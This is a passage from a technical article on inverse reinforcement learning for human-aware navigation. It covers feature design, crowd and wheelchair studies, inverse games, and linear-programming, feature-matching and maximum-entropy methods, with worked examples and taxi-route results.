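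Direction can matter as much as distance. *Learning Human-Aware Path Planning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (Pérez-Higueras, Caballero and Merino, 2018) describes five features: the distance to the goal, the distance to the closest obstacle, and three that measure closeness to the front, back and side of each person. A reward that uses them can penalise cutting in front of someone more than passing behind.

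In a weighted sum, going from no neighbours to one must change the reward by the same amount as going from five to six. Researchers often avoid this by sorting a measurement into bins, such as low, medium and high density, and giving each bin its own weight. The reward can then rise sharply between two bins, but it ignores differences within a bin.

Some natural features don't fit an MDP easily. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* scores a robot's whole path on its smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far it makes pedestrians deviate, progress, smoothness and number of collisions. The smallest distance is not a sum over steps, so an MDP can include it only if the state also records the smallest distance so far. Measuring how far a pedestrian deviated requires guessing where they would have gone without the robot.

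*Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) objects that hand-made features only move the designer's assumptions from the reward to the features. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested a method without hand-made features. An expert steered a robot along 300 paths past people standing still. A neural network learned to predict the path from an image showing obstacles, people and the goal, and a motion planner used its prediction. The resulting paths were about as close to the expert's as those from two IRL methods that used the five features. This suggests that imitation does not require hand-made features, at least among people who are not moving. Such features still make a reward easier to inspect, though a missing feature can distort the weights of the others.

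### Moving with a simulated crowd

*Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments* (Henry, Vollmer et al., 2010) uses binned features to teach a simulated robot to move with the flow of people. The states are grid cells with headings in steps of 45°. Each action has four bins for density, twelve for the relative direction and speed of people nearby, and one feature for distance, for a total of 17 weights.

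Earlier methods assumed that the demonstrator knew every feature along the route in advance. But people in a shopping centre can't see how crowded it is around the next corner, so Henry and colleagues assumed that a person sees only a small area, plans a route using typical conditions elsewhere, and plans again after a few steps. During training, they compared each demonstration with the model's predictions only over those next few steps. Otherwise the method might treat a sensible change of plan as a preference for detours.

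The robot also needs estimates for the places it cannot see. Henry and colleagues first built a map of average density and flow with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating values between and beyond measured points. They then measured how far the robot's current observations departed from the average and spread that difference over the surrounding area. If the robot observes that part of a corridor is busier than usual, the estimated density a little further on also rises, with the effect fading at greater distances.

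The learned weights gave a small penalty to walking with a flow of people and a much larger one to walking in other directions. Over six runs, the average distance between the robot's path and a simulated person's path was 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the shortest path. In a scene with three opposing streams, which was not in the training data, the robot joined a stream moving in its direction.

These results are easier to achieve in simulation than they would be with real pedestrians. The simulated people choose paths using a cost function that the simulator's designers wrote, so the central assumption of IRL is true of them by construction. The shortest path is also a weak baseline, since it does not account for the crowd.

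### A wheelchair among real people

*Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Pineau, 2016) applied the idea to a robotic wheelchair. The states were the cells in front of the chair, and the actions were moves into adjacent cells. Software used colour and depth measurements from the chair's camera to estimate how many people were in each nearby cell and how they were moving. An expert drove the chair for 17 recordings of one to three minutes each, mostly in an open laboratory and never in a hallway.

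Each cell has twelve features, made from four measurements with three bins each. To remove features that didn't help, Kim and Pineau used L1 regularisation, which in effect means choosing the weights w to maximise

L(w) − λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here L(w) measures how well the weights account for the driver's choices, and λ is a penalty the researcher sets. A small weight helps only if it improves L(w) by more than λ per unit of weight. Otherwise the best weight is exactly zero, which removes the feature from the reward function.

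Kim and Pineau give these typical weights. They are costs, so the chair prefers lower numbers.

| Measurement | Low bin | Medium bin | High bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | −2.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Density | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Distance to goal | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Speed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"High" direction means that people are moving into the cell from next door, and "low" means that the people in it are leaving. If two cells are equally far from the goal, a crowded one that is emptying has a cost of 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −1.0, while an empty one that someone is about to enter has a cost of −1.2 + 1.7 + 0.3 = 0.8. The chair therefore heads for the cell that people are leaving, much as a person would step behind someone crossing their path.

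The weights on speed surprised Kim and Pineau, who suggest that people in a crowd may all walk at similar speeds. If so, the zeros mean only that speed did not help explain these recordings. The chair moved at a constant speed, so the driver could not have shown a preference for slowing down near a fast walker.

Kim and Pineau compared the result with a human driver and with the Dynamic Window Approach, a standard obstacle-avoidance method that used laser sensors here. Each controller made ten runs per test.

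| Test | Closest distance to a pedestrian (m): human / standard / IRL | Time to goal (s): human / standard / IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaching | 1.64 / 1.16 / 1.62 | 10.5 / 11.0 / 11.6 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 1.49 / 0.75 / 1.50 | 11.6 / 13.2 / 11.6 |
| Several pedestrians | 1.00 / 0.86 / 1.13 | 9.5 / 12.1 / 8.6 |
| Busy hallway | 0.97 / 0.73 / 1.06 | 41.3 / 45.3 / 49.4 |

With IRL, the chair kept nearly the same distance from people as the human driver did, including in a hallway unlike anything in its training data. This is decent evidence of transfer, though the chair was not fully autonomous there. A person sitting in it issued 18% of the commands in the IRL runs, compared with 68% in the runs with the standard method. In the IRL runs, this was mostly because the camera could not see people beside or behind the chair.

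It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning. Kim and Pineau acknowledge that the standard method has succeeded mostly in static surroundings, and it did not use the same features as the learned method. A more direct test would keep the features and replace the learned weights with hand-tuned ones.

### Comparing feature sets

Henry and colleagues used different features, learning algorithms and settings from Kim and Pineau, so their results cannot show which features work better. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) observed that researchers usually chose features ad hoc, without testing the alternatives. They used their software to compare two IRL approaches and several feature sets on the same task, guiding a robot through large simulated crowds, and scored the results with both objective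 and subjective measures.

Baghi and Dudek report that Vasquez and colleagues examined features based on the motion of nearby pedestrians and found that learned weights did better than manually tuned ones. This result supplies some of the evidence missing from the wheelchair study. But simulated pedestrians react as programmed, so a feature that resembles the simulator's rules may look more useful in simulation than it would in a station.

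### Obstacles or other agents

All three studies infer one reward, for one walker or robot, and treat everyone else as part of the environment. *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot* (Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues, 2014) says that robotics has traditionally treated pedestrians as moving obstacles. This approach keeps the problem an ordinary MDP but leaves out how people make room for each other.

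Suppose two people walk straight towards each other and each steps half a metre aside, so that they pass one metre apart. In a model where the other person keeps going straight, the first person's path leaves a gap of only half a metre. A reward function fitted with this model implies that the first person is content with half a metre, when they were counting on the other person to step aside too.

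The alternative is to give each person a reward of their own. The best path for each now depends on what the others do, and their best paths depend on the first person's in turn, which makes the problem a game. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which, as *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) defines it, each agent's decision is optimal given the decisions of the rest. Write πᵢ for person i's policy, π₋ᵢ for everyone else's and Vᵢ for person i's expected total reward. An equilibrium π⋆ satisfies, for every person i and every alternative policy πᵢ:

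Vᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π₋ᵢ⋆) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ⋆)

A game can have several equilibria. If two people meeting in a corridor care only about not colliding, both keeping to their right and both keeping to their left are equilibria. A single-agent method applied to data from a city where everyone keeps right may infer that people like the right-hand side. In the game, people can keep right without any such preference, and the same people might keep left just as willingly somewhere else.

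Inferring the rewards from the behaviour is called an inverse game, which *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) describes as the multi-agent equivalent of IRL. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) defines the problem as finding the cost weights for all agents under which the demonstration is most likely, provided that their strategies form an equilibrium. Testing one set of weights can therefore require solving a game. With eight moves each, five people have 32,768 joint moves at every step, and 30 people have about 10²⁷.

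Researchers have reduced this computation in different ways. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) models everyone's continuous paths together as one cooperative outcome, separating discrete decisions such as passing left or right from natural variation in the paths. Baghi and Dudek note that this does not scale to a few dozen people. *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) lets each agent pursue its own reward and act imperfectly, so the method also covers people who do not cooperate. Chandra and colleagues developed a multi-agent method for real crowds, where learning many walkers' rewards at once had been intractable.

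Some evidence suggests that modeling walking as a game is worth the extra work. In a social-navigation benchmark with a known true policy, *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* reports that a policy learned as a game performed about as well as the true one and better than a policy that ignored interaction. Real walkers also have to guess what others want, and *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) infers those guesses too. These methods are probably unnecessary for a robot crossing a nearly empty square. An architect planning a corridor has more reason to model walking as a game, because people in a narrow space constantly rely on each other to move over.

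## Inferring a reward from behaviour assumed to be optimal

Once a researcher has chosen the states, actions, dynamics and features, only the reward is unknown. The earliest machine-learning methods for inferring it use the simplest model of the demonstrator, which assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Every observed choice then implies an inequality that the reward must satisfy.

### When a known policy is optimal

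Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the dynamics, and that the reward depends only on the state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make the policy optimal. Write the rewards of the n states as a column of numbers R, and the policy's values in those states as a column V. Two kinds of n × n matrix describe the dynamics:

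- P⋆, whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes the policy's action in s;
- Pₐ, whose row for state s gives the same probabilities if the agent takes action a instead.

The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads:

V = R + γP⋆V

Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP⋆)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Therefore

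V = (I − γP⋆)⁻¹R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals I + γP⋆ + γ²P⋆² + …, so each entry is the discounted number of visits that an agent starting in one state will make to another.

By Bellman's equation, a policy is optimal if no change of a single action would raise the total from any state. The agent collects the present state's reward whatever it does, so only the expected value of the next state matters. The policy is therefore optimal if P⋆V ≥ PₐV in every row, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

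(P⋆ − Pₐ)(I − γP⋆)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Read from right to left, the formula takes the rewards, converts them into values, and compares the policy's action with action a. It contains one inequality for each alternative action in each state, so a grid of 3,600 cells with five moves per cell has 14,400 inequalities.

In a simple example, a pavement has an empty half and a crowded half. A walker can choose either half at each step and always chooses the empty one. With γ = 0.9, the empty half has a value of 10R₁ and the crowded half R₂ + 9R₁, where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards. The difference is R₁ − R₂, so the walker's behaviour is optimal whenever R₁ ≥ R₂. Many pairs of rewards satisfy this condition, including 1 and 0, 1 and 0.9, and −5 and −600.

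Setting R = 0 satisfies the condition for any policy, because every value is then zero and so is the left-hand side. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that any other constant reward has the same defect, since an agent that receives the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer one action to another. Requiring the policy to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude constant rewards. But Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, that rewards arbitrarily close to zero would remain.

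*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) shows that even that stricter requirement is impossible to meet for some policies. For example, a walker may always stay in whichever half of the pavement they start in. The condition then requires the empty half to be worth at least as much as the crowded half, and the reverse, so the two rewards must be equal. The walker probably stays on one side because changing sides takes effort, but a reward that depends only on the state cannot include that effort.

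### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the many rewards that satisfy the condition. They preferred rewards that separate the observed action from the next best one as widely as possible, and, other things being equal, rewards with small numbers. Their method maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P⋆ − Pₐ)(I − γP⋆)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and a limit Rmax on the size of each reward. The minimum runs over the actions other than the observed one, so it picks out the closest competitor in each state. Without the limit, doubling R would double every gap, and the total could grow forever. The number λ sets the penalty on large rewards. After some rewriting, this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

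On the pavement, with Rmax = 1, the program maximises 2(R₁ − R₂) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). The solution is R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −1 if λ is below 2, and R = 0 if λ is above 2, because the penalty then outweighs any gain. Larger problems have a similar threshold, and Fischer describes a λ just below it as a sensible choice because it gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. The two rewards are equal and opposite because wider gaps raise the program's objective, so they are not evidence that the walker dislikes the crowded half exactly as much as they like the empty one.

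Ng and Russell first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right, the only square with a reward. It can move in four directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The programmer Shaz-5 repeated the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and obtained a reward close to the true one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that the estimate becomes simpler as λ rises. The test suits the method rather well, since the penalty favours rewards that are zero in most squares, and the true reward is zero in 24 of the 25.

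The second test was the mountain-car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, so there are infinitely many inequalities. Ng and Russell checked the inequalities only at a sample of states and wrote the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of position. Because there might be no such sum that made the observed policy exactly optimal, they allowed violations but gave them double weight. The true reward was −1 per step until the car reached the goal, and the recovered reward had the same general structure.

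Both tests supplied the full policy. When only recordings of the demonstrator are available, Ng and Russell proposed comparing the demonstrator's estimated total reward with that of other policies, adding a new policy each round. This method gave reasonable results on a continuous version of the grid. Parr (2024) calls the algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step" in *Learning From Observing Behavior*.

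Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the recovered reward wrong. Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random problems with five states and five actions, estimated the dynamics from samples, and checked whether the recovered reward made the observed policy optimal under the true dynamics. Ng and Russell's program often failed this check. An alternative that finds the smallest reward satisfying every inequality by a margin of at least 1 succeeded almost every time, given enough samples. The original program probably failed because it allows some inequalities to hold with zero margin, so a tiny error in the dynamics can reverse the preferred action.

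### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng can guarantee a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's, without recovering the reward, because they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of those features:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

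Because the reward is linear, a policy π has expected total reward w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward for every w. In the three-path example, the 100 walkers average 11.4 metres and 0.9 close passes, for an average reward of −(11.4w₁ + 0.9w₂). Any robot with the same two averages earns the same average reward, even if w₁ and w₂ are unknown.

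An approximate match is enough. If μ_E denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations and w has length at most 1, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

so a policy within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations is also within ε of their performance. If the true reward isn't quite linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

To find a matching policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing weights and solving the forward problem:

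1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, for which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Parr explains that the loop adds policies one at a time because requiring the demonstrator to do at least as well as every possible policy would take an exponential number of constraints. With five possible moves in each of 3,600 cells, there are about 10²⁵¹⁶ deterministic policies.

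When the loop stops, no weights make the demonstrator better than every policy in the collection by more than ε. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as the demonstrator under the true weights, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

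The weights in step 2 mainly distinguish the demonstrator from the policies found so far, so Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes them as a classifier.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. This bound is conservative, and comes to about 77,000 demonstrations with 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. In a simulated 128 × 128 grid, their algorithm approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in states the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. However, that method is a weak form of behaviour cloning, and the true reward in the grid was exactly linear in the features.

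### Five ways to drive on a motorway

Abbeel and Ng also built a driving simulator in which the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five features record the car's lateral position and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, including a "nice" style that avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and a "nasty" one that hits as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

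The learned policies reproduced every style, at least qualitatively. The table gives some of the feature expectations, scaled so that the lane figures are roughly shares of driving time.

| Style | Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | collision | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nice | right lane | 0.598 | 0.604 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | collision | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
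| Nasty | middle lane | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.049 |
| Middle lane only | collision | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Middle lane only | middle lane | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.813 |

Most of the weights make sense. The nice driver's weight on collisions is negative, and the nasty driver's is strongly positive. But the driver who stayed in the middle lane has weights of −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left. That driver never entered either lane, so the demonstration contains no evidence that they disliked one more than the other. A copy of their driving would be fine, but the weights would mislead a road planner who read them as preferences.

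### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, treat the task as structured prediction, which means predicting a whole object, such as a path, rather than a single label. Their training examples can come from many maps, with different starts and goals. For each demonstrated path y_E and every alternative y on the same map, they require

w · f(y_E) + ζ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y)

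Here f(y) is the total of each feature along path y, and L(y) measures how far y departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the cells that only y visits. The demonstration must therefore outscore a very different path by a larger margin than a similar one. The slack ζ allows violations of this requirement but carries a penalty, so the method selects small weights that need little slack.

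In each round of training, a planner finds the best path on a map that gives extra reward to cells away from the demonstration. The method then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path. In one test on satellite images, a planner trained on a single example path along a road learned to follow roads in another part of the map, and one trained on a single path through trees learned to stay hidden.

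Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the demonstrator's next move. It was right 70–85% of the time, yet its paths were poor. If errors are independent, even a classifier that is right 85% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting 20 moves in a row right. A planner avoids this problem because it chooses the whole path at once. But the demonstrations still need to be nearly optimal. Otherwise, Fischer notes, the method often fails to find a reward that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

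### The three paths again

Suppose the observer of the three-path example sees only walkers who take path B. If they are optimal, B's penalty must be no larger than A's or C's:

11w₁ + w₂ ≤ 10w₁ + 2w₂, so w₂ ≥ w₁

11w₁ + w₂ ≤ 13w₁, so w₂ ≤ 2w₁

Unless both weights are zero, w₂/w₁ must lie between 1 and 2. The walkers would accept a detour of at least one metre, but not more than two, to avoid a close pass. Maximising the margin gives a ratio of 1.5, at which B beats both alternatives by the penalty for half a metre. The data fit 1.1 or 1.9 equally well, and a thousand more walkers on path B wouldn't narrow the range. A different group, where avoiding a close pass adds 1.5 metres, would halve the range.

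The full data are harder to explain with a single reward. Twenty walkers took A, which is optimal only if the ratio is at most 1, and 30 took C, which is optimal only if it is at least 2, so no ratio makes both optimal. A and B tie at a ratio of 1, and B and C tie at a ratio of 2, but all three tie only when w₁ and w₂ are both zero. The only reward of this form that makes all 100 walkers optimal is therefore R = 0.

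Feature matching can still imitate the crowd. The only mixture of the three paths that averages 11.4 metres and 0.9 close passes is the observed one, 20% A, 50% B and 30% C. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can approach it by mixing policies that are optimal for different weights. This would suit the delivery robot, but it doesn't give the architect a single ratio. Perhaps the walkers have different weights, 20 with a ratio below 1, 50 between 1 and 2, and 30 above 2. Or they may share the same weights and sometimes take a path that isn't the best, as probabilistic demonstrator models usually assume.

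## Inferring a reward from imperfect behaviour: maximum entropy and Bayesian methods

A probabilistic model of the demonstrator can explain the choices of all 100 walkers in the three-path example with one set of weights, because it gives every path some probability, with worse paths less likely. The observer can then look for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable.

### Two models of noisy choice

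The Boltzmann-rational model turns the optimal Q-function into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

The number β sets how closely behaviour follows reward. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour. With β = 1, raising an action's Q⋆ by one unit makes that action about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

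This model is slightly inconsistent. Q⋆ is the total reward for acting optimally after the current step, so a Boltzmann-rational walker makes mistakes now but plans as though it will make none later.

The maximum-causal-entropy model assumes instead that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(sₜ) ) ], where H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

H(s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The number α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective follows from a softened form of Bellman's equation:

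Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) / α)

The last line has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, with 1/α in place of β and Q_soft in place of Q⋆. Unlike Q⋆, Q_soft accounts for randomness in the agent's later actions.

Someone who sometimes slips up may sensibly take a direct train instead of a route that is slightly faster if they make every connection. Skalse and Abate give this example and suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures the reasoning. The match is only rough because adding a terrible option to a state never lowers its soft value, even if the person might choose it by mistake. The bonus raises the value of states with many acceptable actions, but it doesn't penalise states where a mistake would do serious harm.

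*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares the Boltzmann and maximum entropy models on three equally good routes. The first junction offers either route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The Boltzmann model gives the two roads equal probability, so route 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, because the soft value of the road that splits is higher by ln 2 (taking α as 1). Ziebart and colleagues regard the Boltzmann result as a defect, because under that model the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

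Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same soft equations from a different account of the randomness. In this account, each person has preferences unknown to the observer, such as a wish to look in a shop window, and picks the best option without error. If these hidden preferences follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices have exactly the soft probabilities. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies.

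The two accounts predict the same behaviour, so no amount of choice data can show which is right. They differ on whether the 20 walkers on path A made a mistake or had their own reasons. A designer might want a delivery robot to avoid repeating a mistake, but would have less cause to correct a choice made for good reasons.

### Deriving the maximum-entropy distribution

Ziebart and colleagues started from Abbeel and Ng's finding that a policy that matches the demonstrator's average features earns the same average reward. Many distributions over paths can have the same average features. In the three-path example, only one distribution matches the demonstrator's averages, but adding a path D, 12 metres long with one close pass, makes others possible. The distributions below all average 11.4 metres and 0.9 close passes.

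| A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 14% | 56% | 24% | 6% | 1.11 |
| 0% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.80 |

The third row assumes that nobody takes A, but an observer who knows only the averages has no reason to assume this. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, here the second row, because it adds no preference beyond what the averages require.

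The general solution takes only a few lines. Write P(y) for the probability of path y, f(y) for its feature totals and f̃ for the observed averages. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(y) ln P(y), subject to Σ P(y) f(y) = f̃ and Σ P(y) = 1

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each condition, here a list of numbers w for the features and a single number c for the total. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(y) is zero:

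−ln P(y) − 1 + w · f(y) + c = 0

So ln P(y) equals w · f(y) plus a constant, and

P(y) = exp(w · f(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w · f(y′)) over all paths y′

If w · f(y) is treated as the reward of path y, each path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. However, the original problem doesn't involve rewards, and the weights were introduced as multipliers to enforce the averages. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) say that the resemblance between the soft equations and Bellman's only "somewhat" justifies treating them as reward weights. They also show that when every action has a deterministic outcome, the maximum-causal-entropy model produces this same distribution over paths.

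Maximising entropy in this way gives the same weights as maximising the probability of the demonstrations under the exponential formula. The slope of that probability's logarithm with respect to the weights is the observed feature averages minus the averages the model predicts. For deterministic dynamics, the logarithm has no local peaks lower than its maximum, so a program that keeps adjusting the weights to increase it will reach the best fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the Boltzmann model lacks this property, so a search for its best weights can get stuck.

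### The algorithm

With α = 1 and a fixed number of steps, the procedure is:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations, and start with any weights, such as zero.
2. Backward pass: compute Q_soft and V_soft for the last step, then the step before it, and so on back to the first.
3. Convert these values into a policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)).
4. Forward pass: begin with the demonstrators' starting states and follow the policy and dynamics forward, recording the expected number of visits to each state.
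5. Multiply the expected visits by the features to get the averages that the current weights predict.
6. Change the weights by a small multiple of the observed averages minus the predicted ones, and return to step 2 until the two agree.

The two passes avoid listing every path. A grid with five moves per cell has about 95 trillion sequences of 20 moves. If the grid has 3,600 cells and moves are deterministic, the backward pass covers them in about 360,000 operations.

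Snoswell, Singh and Ye found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the algorithm Ziebart and colleagues published only approximates the expected visits, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most public implementations had copied that algorithm. Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact version that also accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and it recovered rewards more accurately in their experiments.

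### Fitting the three paths

The three-path example is small enough to solve by hand. The weights are penalties here, so P(path) is proportional to exp(−(w₁ × length + w₂ × close passes)). Taking the ratio of two paths removes Z:

ln(50/20) = w₂ − w₁ = 0.916

ln(30/50) = w₂ − 2w₁ = −0.511

Subtracting the second line from the first gives w₁ = ln(5/3) − ln(2/5) = 1.427, and then w₂ = 2.343. The ratio is 1.64, so a close pass costs these walkers as much as 1.64 metres of detour. The weights reproduce the data:

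| Path | Reward | exp(reward), relative to B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −(14.27 + 4.69) = −18.96 | 0.4 | 20% |
| B | −(15.70 + 2.34) = −18.04 | 1.0 | 50% |
| C | −18.55 | 0.6 | 30% |

An architect now has the single ratio that assuming optimal behaviour could not provide. Only the ratio of the weights has a clear meaning, because doubling β and halving both weights gives the same shares. The size of the weights therefore reflects both how consistent the walkers are and how much they care.

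The sign of w₁ changes as the gradient algorithm converges to these weights. With the weights at zero, the model predicts that a third of the walkers take each path, which gives averages of 11.33 metres and 1.0 close passes. The real walkers average 11.4 metres, so the first step makes w₁ slightly negative, which would mean that they prefer longer paths. As w₂ rises, the model moves walkers to path C, the predicted average length rises above 11.4 metres, and w₁ turns positive. It would therefore be a mistake to infer preferences from the weights before the algorithm has converged.

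The perfect fit is no evidence for the model, because two weights can match any two independent shares. A fourth path would test the model. If path D had been available and nobody had taken it, the averages would be the same, and the fitted model would predict 14, 56, 24 and 6 walkers. The weights would rise to 2.23 and 3.62, but their ratio would only fall from 1.64 to 1.62.

Near-duplicate paths cause a worse problem. Suppose a lamp post stands on path B and walkers can pass it on either side without affecting the reward. With the original weights, the model now counts B as two paths and predicts that 67% of walkers take it, with 13% on A and 20% on C. A lamp post would hardly attract walkers from the other paths. The Boltzmann model avoids this error if walkers choose a side after choosing a path, so the branching effect that Ziebart and colleagues regard as a defect is sometimes realistic.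 A fine grid contains huge numbers of near-duplicate paths, which matters if some routes have many more variants than others.

### When outcomes are random

When the dynamics are random, a path depends on chance as well as choice. Ziebart and colleagues first handled this by multiplying exp(w · f(y)) by the probability of every transition along the path, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

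An invented example shows what can go wrong. A walker can cross a railway by a bridge, for a reward of −3, or try a gate that is open half the time. The reward is 0 if the gate is open and −10 if it is locked and the walker has to turn back. Trying the gate is worth −5 on average, so the bridge is better. The formula gives these relative probabilities:

- bridge: exp(−3) = 0.050
- gate, open: 0.5 × exp(0) = 0.5
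- gate, locked: 0.5 × exp(−10) = 0.00002

The model therefore predicts that 91% of people try the gate. Gleave and Toyer explain that an agent in this model can in effect choose a lucky outcome, with a penalty equal to the logarithm of one divided by the outcome's probability. For a 50% chance, the penalty is only 0.69, much smaller than the penalty for using the bridge.

This would also distort an inferred reward. Suppose 12% of real walkers try the gate. Lowering the reward for the locked gate further barely changes the prediction, so the method has to lower the reward for the open gate instead, to about −4.3. That would imply that people like an open gate even less than a bridge. A pedestrian who steps towards a gap in a crowd takes a similar gamble, because the gap may close.

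This happens because the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of both the world and the agent's choices. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the choices, using −ln π(aₜ | sₜ) at each step, and the agent can condition only on what it has already seen. The soft equations average V_soft over the possible next states before taking the exponential, so the gate scores −5 and the model predicts that 12% of people try it.

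Snoswell and colleagues later replaced the heuristic argument for the original formula with a rigorous derivation. They showed that it gives the distribution closest to the world's own dynamics among those that match the features. The formula itself is unchanged, so it would still favour the gate.

### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Treating the dynamics of driving as deterministic is reasonable because a turn nearly always leads to the intended road. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and over 900,000 actions. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights on 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

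The recordings contained about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. To save time, they fitted the weights by comparing each route with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives. Each method predicted the route of every test trip, given its start and destination.

| Method | Distance shared with real route | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability of real route |
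|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

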